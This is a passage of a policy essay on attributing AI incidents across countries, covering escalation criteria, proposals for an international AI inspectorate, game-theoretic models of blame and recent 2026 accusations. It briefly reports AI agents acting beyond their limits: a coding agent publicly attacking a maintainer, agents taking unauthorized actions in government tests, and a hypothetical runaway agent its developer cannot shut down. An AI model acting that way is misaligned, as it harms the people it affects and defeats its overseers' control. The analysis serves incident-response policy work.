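Proposals for a neutral body to attribute cyberattacks lacked support partly because the countries best at attribution had little to gain. The United States and Britain can already trace many attacks themselves, and they choose when to name a culprit. A neutral body could have contradicted them in public or named an attacker they preferred not to name. Countries that carry out attacks had even less reason to support it. The smaller countries that would have benefited most could not supply the intelligence it needed.

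Security companies also already publish attributions. They own much of the evidence and make money from it, so they have little incentive to give it to a consortium. The companies with the most relevant data are largely American, and Microsoft had paid for RAND's study, so a Chinese or Russian official could easily have dismissed the result.

Eichensehr, the legal scholar who wants accusers to publish their evidence, thinks a central body should only supplement the many governments and companies that now trace attacks. They can check one another, but if a single body replaced them, nobody else might be able to catch its mistakes. That is a good reason not to give any future AI investigator a monopoly.

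### When an AI incident should go to other countries

Before anyone can call in an international investigator, somebody has to decide that an incident is serious enough. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria, which they arrange as a flowchart. In the hospital case, they would work roughly like this:

| Question | Answer for the hospital attack |
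|---|---|
| Was AI a causal factor? | Probably. If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while investigators look for more |
| Is the incident in scope? | Yes. The framework says it excludes no field, including the military |
| Does it meet an immediate trigger? | Yes, if somebody stole the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has contained the theft, or if the developer can no longer shut the agent down. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would also count |
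| Is it part of a pattern? | Perhaps, if other hospitals report attacks by the same model or tool |
| Is the harm severe? | It has to reach the fourth or fifth level on a five-level scale |
| Does containing the spread take several countries? | Yes, if the agent is moving between networks in different countries |
| Does permanent harm have effects abroad? | Probably not for one hospital |
| Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? | If so, other countries should get an alert |

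The possible outcomes are to escalate, send an alert or do nothing. A yes to the immediate triggers is enough to escalate, even if nobody has been hurt yet. This matters for stolen weights because a developer may know about the theft long before it could learn of any harm.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 criteria and left out the attacker's intent. They argue that investigators can rarely determine intent in the first hours and don't need to know it to decide whether to call for help. International health rules similarly require a country to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. A could therefore ask for help without accusing B.

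They tried the framework on ten documented cases. It escalated five, including GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, sent alerts for two, and discarded three. One alert concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, although nobody had identified the operator or the model. One discarded case was Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets. This is odd because the framework excludes no field, and it suggests that an attack by B's army might also fall outside the framework in practice.

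Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. Better criteria also cannot solve the problem that developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. In other cases, developers may see nothing. Gomez and colleagues found that a Russian propaganda network had produced no signal in any developer's systems, although chatbots were repeating articles it had seeded across the internet. Journalists, auditors and intelligence agencies discovered the network.

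The framework also doesn't specify who should receive an escalated case. In December 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries to discuss serious AI incidents. It wrote in a heading that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only."

### An "IAEA for AI"

People most often propose an AI version of the IAEA, usually meaning an inspectorate that checks whether labs are following agreed rules. Such an inspectorate might also investigate incidents, since it would already have inspectors, contacts and a legal right to enter data centers. But the debate has not focused on investigation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven types, from building scientific consensus to sharing benefits, and none is primarily about finding out who caused an incident.

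In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage favors an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He says it would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for caring only about the facts, which it could build with an international staff and strict procedures. He also thinks AI hardware is easier to monitor than nuclear material, because so few companies can make advanced chips.

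However, people can accept an investigator's facts and still fight. Brundage was writing while bombs were falling on Iran, even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country's nuclear program. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but they have much more trouble telling whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. Investigators of the hospital attack could have the same trouble finding out whether B's government had approved it.

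Wasil similarly concludes from the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia that international inspectors can establish facts, but powerful countries decide what happens next. When the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open a formal investigation.

Some of this can be done without a new organization. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She thought the easiest of her main examples would be a public database of model releases, company announcements, chip shipments and similar information, because researchers could build it without asking anyone's permission. Investigators could use the database to list models that might have been involved. She rated a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data center as much less feasible, because it needs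 a central authority that does not exist. The inventory would be more useful to investigators, since it could reveal machines that a suspect had left out of its account.

Countries could also make their evidence compatible before they agree on anything else. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, recommends common incident categories, event records that work across borders, and reliable ways to identify a model. These measures would at least stop A and B from arguing about whether two logs described the same event.

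### The Manchester Compact and calls to Beijing

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK will seek during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there would include most of the countries that matter in a dispute over attribution.

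It is still a proposal. "Independent checks" could include investigating an incident, but the phrase seems more naturally to mean testing models before their release. A duty to disclose incidents would help more directly. If C had promised to tell other G20 members when one of its labs lost control of an agent, A might hear about the lab's test before accusing B.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China do not appear to have announced a channel for AI incidents. Their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a way to report an escaped AI agent.

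A channel would be useful mostly in the first hours, when C might want to tell A that the agent was its own but had not acted on orders. The United States and Russia have had a line for cyber incidents since 2013, and the White House used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. But a line only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defense secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

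### What a working investigator would need

The most important requirement is that states consent to investigations in advance. If B can decide after an attack whether to admit investigators, it will weigh what they might find. If B had already consented by treaty, A could start an investigation by itself, and B could stop it only by breaking the treaty. The investigators' mandate should also not depend on the Security Council, where a single veto ended the first inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

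The investigators should include people from rival countries. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese engineer who had personally matched a lab's logs with the hospital's than an American one, and the reverse would be true in Washington. Some investigators might report to their intelligence services, but the body could limit the damage by keeping the evidence on its own machines and giving each specialist only the part they needed.

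The investigators would also need the power to preserve evidence before they had permission to read it. Within a day of A's request, hosting companies and the hospital should have to stop deleting records from the relevant hours and deposit sealed copies with the body. The OPCW's stored gas cylinder was valuable because it was still there when Syria finally cooperated. The body should also keep reference copies of models. Markers in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun were useful evidence only because laboratories knew what Syria's stockpile contained, and investigators will learn little from a model on a seized server unless they have other models to compare it with.

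Investigators should publish their methods and each test's error rate before a case begins. They should also keep technical, operational and command findings separate, as Malik and colleagues do, and say so if the evidence supports only one.

Members who disagree should be able to explain why in the published report. Annex 13 gives governments a similar option, but explanations from the individual experts would be more informative. If a dissenting member from B thought the logs were forged, readers could judge the member's reasons, or see that the member gave none.

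The major powers have accepted parts of this for other technologies:

| Commitment | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-accident investigations under Annex 13 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Chemical weapons inspections on 12 hours' notice, with no right to refuse | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| IAEA inspections at home | Only at civilian sites it offers | Only at civilian sites it offers | Only at civilian sites it offers |
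| UN–OPCW team to name culprits in Syria, 2015 | Voted for | Voted for, then vetoed its renewal | Voted for |
| OPCW power to name culprits, 2018 | Voted against | Voted against | Voted for |

These commitments have rarely required much of them. No state is known to have requested one of the short-notice chemical inspections, and the votes on Syria concerned investigations of another country. None of the three has agreed to let an international body freeze or read the records of its AI companies.

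A group of willing countries could start a body without them by setting up the sealed storage, hiring the experts and practicing on incidents that the developer had already admitted, such as OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. The body's findings would not bind B, and B would probably call it biased. But the body would have the hospital's disks and whatever logs friendly hosting companies had deposited, and B could bring its own evidence there if it later wanted to clear its name.

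## Politicized blame

Even if A had a neutral investigator, its ministers would probably speak before the experts had finished. Reporters will ask on the first morning who attacked the hospital. B may be a rival that the ministers already want to punish, or a trading partner they don't want to offend.

Blame is politicized when a government decides whether to accuse somebody on grounds other than the evidence. A refusal to accuse can be politicized too, as when country A's analysts are nearly certain that country B ordered an attack, but A's ministers claim not to know who did it because they need B's natural gas.

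A minister who makes a false accusation because careful analysts got it wrong, and who withdraws it when they find the error, has made an honest mistake rather than politicized the blame. An accusation can also be true even when it benefits the accuser. Blaming Russia for NotPetya suited governments that wanted sanctions on Russia, but the evidence supported it.

Two questions help in judging whether a government's accusation is politicized: would it have accused an ally on the same evidence, and does it revise its account when the evidence changes? Outsiders can rarely answer the first question, but they can often answer the second by waiting for new evidence.

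### When victims speak up

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models blame as a two-player game. One player decides whether to attack. If it does, the other decides whether to blame the attacker publicly or stay silent.

The attacker is vulnerable if public blame would hurt it. The victim is "knowledgeable" if it knows whether the attacker is vulnerable. It may not know because it can't convincingly trace the attack, or because it can't tell how much the attacker would mind being blamed.

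| Victim's choice | If the attacker is vulnerable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The victim gains *g* and the attacker loses *l* | The victim pays *C*, or a smaller cost *c* if it is knowledgeable |
| Stay silent | The victim pays *n*, or a larger cost *N* if it is knowledgeable | The same |

Staying silent hurts a government because the public wants a response, especially if people think the government knows who was responsible. But blaming an attacker that can safely ignore the accusation makes the victim look weak and may provoke retaliation.

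Let *v* be the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. A victim that isn't knowledgeable does better by blaming if

*v* > (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*)

Suppose *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1 for A's ministers. They should then blame B if they think the chance that it would hurt is above 50%. If newspapers start calling the ministers cowards and *n* rises to 4, the threshold falls to 20%, although nobody has learned anything new about the attack.

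A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, but blames an invulnerable one only if *N* is greater than *c*. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not blame Israel for bombing the building at Dair Alzour. Syria presumably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond. In 2016, by contrast, public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic Party, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

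The game can end with no attack, an attack without blame, or an attack with blame. An attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving its ability to attribute attacks. But they think peace is more stable if both sides improve, because a country that can't trace attacks is an easy target and may strike first.

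Better attribution would also stop A from accusing the wrong country, an important benefit that the first conclusion leaves out. The model doesn't include this benefit because its attacker is always guilty. The probability *v* is the chance that blame would hurt, not the chance that the suspect did it. The model also excludes the most cynical case, in which a victim blames somebody it knows to be innocent.

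### How one suspect shields another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers. The defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong attacker, then decides whom to retaliate against. It wants to punish only the guilty party.

To illustrate the main result, suppose that B and another hostile country, D, each attack A ten times a year. The evidence points to D in 70% of D's attacks and 30% of B's, and A retaliates only if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. Seven of every ten attacks that seem to come from D really do, so A retaliates against D.

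Now B triples its attacks to 30 a year. Nine of these will look like D's work, as will seven of D's own attacks. When the evidence points to D, A is only 44% sure that D is responsible, so it does nothing. D can get away with more attacks because B has become the more obvious suspect. But if D doubled its attacks to 20 a year, A would be 61% sure and would start retaliating again.

Baliga and colleagues find that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious and become more aggressive too. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky apply this to American policy, warning that focusing only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to attack and risks retaliation against the wrong party.

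In Baliga and colleagues' model, some improvements in attribution weaken deterrence, including detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify. If A buys a sensor that catches attacks B has disguised as D's, A will see more false evidence against D. A will then trust all evidence against D less, so D will have less reason to fear retaliation if it attacks.

Another problem is pursuing too much certainty. Suppose A has 100 findings against B, of which 80 are right, and it retaliates whenever it is at least 70% sure. A new test then divides them into 50 that are certainly right and 50 that are each 60% likely to be right. A now retaliates only in the first 50 cases, so B escapes punishment for 30 attacks it committed but is also no longer punished for 20 it didn't commit. A government that cares about fairness should want the new test anyway.

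Other improvements do help, such as reducing false alarms. Deterrence is also stronger if the defender misses an attack than if it blames the wrong party, which is a good argument for ministers to admit when they don't yet know who was responsible.

In slides that the research firm NSI put online (2019), Baliga and colleagues advise governments to focus retaliation on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, not the most aggressive ones. This is sensible advice about whom to threaten, but a minister might make the serious mistake of using it to decide whom to suspect.

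### When nobody chose to attack

In November 2011 an intelligence center in Illinois reported that hackers with a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion. The Russian address came from a contractor, whom nobody had phoned before the report went out. He had logged in at the utility's request while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed.

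Both models partly account for such cases. Baliga and colleagues include false alarms, and Edwards and colleagues consider an accident that the victim mistakes for a rival's attack. The victim blames the rival, the rival may treat the blame as an attack on itself, and the game then starts again with the roles reversed. Two countries at peace could end up in a conflict that neither started.

The two models fit a runaway agent less well. The damage is real and the agent has an operator, but no one decided to cause the damage, so there is no decision for a threat of retaliation to change. A threat might make AI labs more careful with their tests, or it might make them hide their accidents. Neither model allows for an innocent suspect opening its records or a responsible one confessing, though OpenAI's admission settled the Hugging Face case.

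### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. The US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. In March 1982 it said the weapons had killed more than 10,000 people, including some in Afghanistan.

Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. But the physical evidence behind Haig's speech was mainly one leaf and stem from Cambodia. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain molds, on them.

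Scientists then found that the yellow spots in other samples were full of pollen. US officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help carry the poison into people's lungs. Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation at Sverdlovsk, and several colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee feces. The pollen came from local plants, and many of the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. In 1984 Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where wild honeybees flying high overhead showered them with yellow spots. Chinese scientists had explained a yellow rain in Jiangsu province the same way in the 1970s.

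The evidence of poison also weakened. The US Army and Britain's chemical defense establishment at Porton Down each tested dozens of samples in their laboratories and found no trichothecenes. An American team that re-interviewed refugees in Thailand found that many earlier accounts were hearsay or had changed.

Some of the dispute remains because bees explain the spots but not the illnesses and deaths, and many Hmong survivors still say that aircraft attacked them. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalyzed declassified records in 2007 and concluded that the evidence strongly but not definitively supported the use of chemical or biological weapons. Soldiers may have used some other chemical, such as a riot-control agent. The claim that yellow rain contained Soviet mold toxins is very probably wrong, but the United States has never withdrawn it.

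Haig's accusation was useful to a government that wanted money for new chemical weapons and was arguing that Moscow broke its treaties, but the officials involved seem to have believed it. It looks politicized mostly because the government, which had made the accusation on the basis of one positive result, did not withdraw it after dozens of negative ones. The British government did not disclose Porton Down's results until 1986, presumably to avoid embarrassing an ally.

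Meselson's record also shows that experts can misjudge accusations. He was skeptical of the American accusations in both cases. He was right about the bees, but at first he found the Soviet story about contaminated meat in Sverdlovsk plausible.

### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation (training on their outputs). The accusation concerns copying and not sabotage, but it raises the same question of how far a government is responsible for what companies do. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Its claims vary a lot in how much support they have:

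| Claim | Support in the advisory |
|---|---|
| The companies used proxies and shared accounts to get around American restrictions | A detailed description of methods, companies and targeted models, but the public can't see the account records |
| Distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop models | An inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| The Chinese government likely knew | No direct evidence |
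| DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on 12 listed American models | A list that doesn't fit the dates |

The list conflicts with the agencies' own dates. They date R1 to early 2025 and DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The original R1 can't have been trained on the output of either. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged records from different periods. The mistake doesn't refute the broader charge, but it gives China an easy reason to doubt the rest.

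The claim about the Chinese government has the greatest diplomatic weight. The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. Awareness is also a much weaker charge than direction, since Beijing could have known that its companies were breaking the terms of use of American services without having told them to.

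China's reply was even less specific. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and that its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance. *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (China Daily, 2026) quotes Mao as adding that open cooperation had helped. *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Mao had not read the specific reports. Mao's denial is therefore no evidence about what the six companies did. Four of them did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

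The advisory's timing is weak evidence about whether its accusation is true. It came out in the same month as planned talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. An earlier White House memo with similar accusations came out in April, a month before Trump was due in Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American officials may have wanted something to bargain with, but a government that wanted a friendly summit could also have delayed a true accusation.

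### What developers gain from blame

OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distillation months before the agencies did. The two companies have the account records, so they were in a good position to know, but they also had a lot to gain. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other Chinese models have been winning American users, partly because they are cheaper. Customers may be less impressed by these models, and politicians more willing to restrict them, if they believe the models are copies.

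Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US government has its own reason to act: to keep copied abilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. That is a fair distinction, but having its own reason to act doesn't give the government its own evidence. If the agencies relied mainly on records from the American companies, their advisory doesn't independently confirm those companies' earlier claims.

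Blaming a foreign state can also help a company after an accident. If the lab in C lost control of an agent, it could say that foreign spies had stolen the model. Customers might more readily forgive a company for being robbed by an intelligence service than for leaving a test connected to the internet. Even a true accusation can be good publicity. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 showed how somebody had misused Claude, but it also showed how capable Claude was.

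Companies may also avoid naming a government because they sell services in its country or fear retaliation against their staff. Investigators should therefore ask for the records behind a company's decision not to name a government, as well as those behind any accusation it makes.

### Britain's warning about Chinese AI

In its annual review, published on November 3, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, said it was highly likely that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne's prepared speech included the words "We know that China highly likely has the intent" to use AI against such targets.

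It is hard to tell how sure Horne was, because people don't usually "know" something that is only highly likely. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90%.

The NCSC also made two separate forecasts. The ransomware forecast did not name an attacker, and most ransomware comes from criminals. The other concerned China's intentions and abilities. A reader who saw both in one news story could easily conclude that the NCSC expected China to hold British hospitals to ransom, which it had not said.

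The NCSC's public judgments about AI itself are fairly modest. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC thinks these groups are more likely to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains that its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. Outsiders can't see the classified intelligence, which probably contains most of the evidence about China's intentions.

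China responded the next day. According to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026), Mao accused the UK of using "speculative language" to smear China without evidence, and of putting the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. Mao also called for new international rules under the United Nations.

Any forecast can fairly be called "speculative," and the UK did not publish evidence of China's intent. But Mao did not address the earlier cases that presumably shaped the forecast. In December 2025, for example, the UK imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over cyberattacks, and China also rejected those sanctions as political manipulation.

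Chinese state media also made a counter-accusation. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who said Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. The article mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. If that report is right, it supports a reasonable point about double standards, but it isn't evidence about China's own plans.

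The article also cites unauthorized actions that AI agents took during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The institute had disclosed these actions itself. A government that admits an accident can expect rivals to use the admission against it, which may make other governments less willing to admit theirs.

### Two ways to be wrong

A can blame B when B is innocent, or it can stay silent while a guilty B denies everything. Suppose that A must choose now. If the harm from a false accusation is *F* and the harm from letting a guilty B deny it is *M*, A should accuse B only if the probability of guilt is greater than

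*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a failure to accuse the responsible party are equally harmful, the threshold for making an accusation is 50%, and the analysts' invented figure of 54% would be enough. If a false accusation is four times as harmful, because it might start a conflict, the threshold is 80%.

But A usually doesn't have to choose now. In the invented case, a match in the lab's logs lowered the probability that B was guilty from 54% to about 0.1%. A minister who blamed B before the lab had searched its logs would have been wrong. Assigning blame quickly makes this error more likely because early evidence comes mostly from the victim, who can see what happened but not who ordered it, so people rely on what they already believed about B.

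The United States nearly had this problem in February 1998, when intruders broke into military computer networks while the Pentagon was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker who had coached them. The government did not have to retract an accusation because it had not publicly blamed Iraq.

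Waiting also has drawbacks. If B is guilty, it gets time to delete records and prepare its story, and other governments may lose interest. But some of the harm people blame on slow attribution comes from slow warnings. A can tell other hospitals on the first day how the agent got in and which servers it used, without saying anything about B.

The players in RAND's exercises could agree on some protective steps without knowing the culprit. But wrongly blaming China could have led them to threaten it when they needed its help.

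Because the designers withheld the culprit's identity, the exercises can't show how often officials would accuse the wrong party. In a later exercise, organizers could give several teams the same early evidence but different true causes, including an accident, and count the wrong accusations after six hours, three days and two weeks. They could also have reporters press half of the teams to name a culprit, to see how much public pressure affects the accusations.

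### How to avoid accusing too soon

One remedy is to label early findings as preliminary. When hackers attacked Poland's energy grid in December 2025, the security firm ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Polish investigators pointed to a different group, linked to Russia's FSB security service, and ABC News reports that Britain and EU states have since blamed the FSB. By stating only medium confidence, ESET had allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. In the hospital case, A could publish what it knows about the server, list the explanations it hasn't ruled out, and give a date for its next update.

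Labeling a finding "preliminary" has limited value because headlines tend to omit the label, and it doesn't help if ministers use the label as cover for accusing B. Saying "B may be responsible, but this is preliminary" would do B nearly as much harm as a firm accusation, so A should keep B's name out of a preliminary report unless people need it to protect themselves.

A could also share its evidence privately before it accuses anyone. If Haig had first sent samples to several allied laboratories and waited for their results, he would probably have learned of the pollen and the negative tests before his speech. A should likewise give its allies the raw records and ask them to look for mistakes.

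Sharing with a suspect is riskier, since B or the lab in C could destroy evidence once it knew what A was looking for. A should first ask hosting companies to preserve their logs, then give the suspects a short deadline to respond. An innocent lab could use that time to find its own runaway agent, and if a guilty lab lied, investigators could check its story.

Governments often issue joint statements, whose value depends on whether each government has examined the evidence for itself. In August 2025 the UK's NCSC and agencies from 12 other countries named three Chinese technology companies that they linked to a worldwide hacking campaign. They also published technical details that network defenders could check, so the statement did not rest on the signatures alone. But nearly all of the countries were close US allies, and one signature from a government on good terms with Beijing might have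 persuaded more doubters than several more from NATO members.

Governments could also decide before an incident what evidence they would need to name a state. Baliga and colleagues find that committing to a policy in advance improves deterrence, though the best policy doesn't always involve more retaliation. Such a commitment would also make politicized blame easier to spot. If a government had promised not to name a state without two independent sources, and then named one based on only one source, reporters could ask why it had broken its own rule.

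Public correction is probably the hardest of these remedies, because a government that admits a false accusation looks careless and weak. Correction is easier for a government that called its first finding preliminary and said what would change its mind. Anthropic retracted part of its explanation for its models' break-ins without having to withdraw the attribution. Governments could do the same by numbering their reports and listing the changes in each version. The September advisory on distillation is marked "Ver 1.0," so the agencies could correct the list of models in a version 1.1 without giving up the rest of their case.
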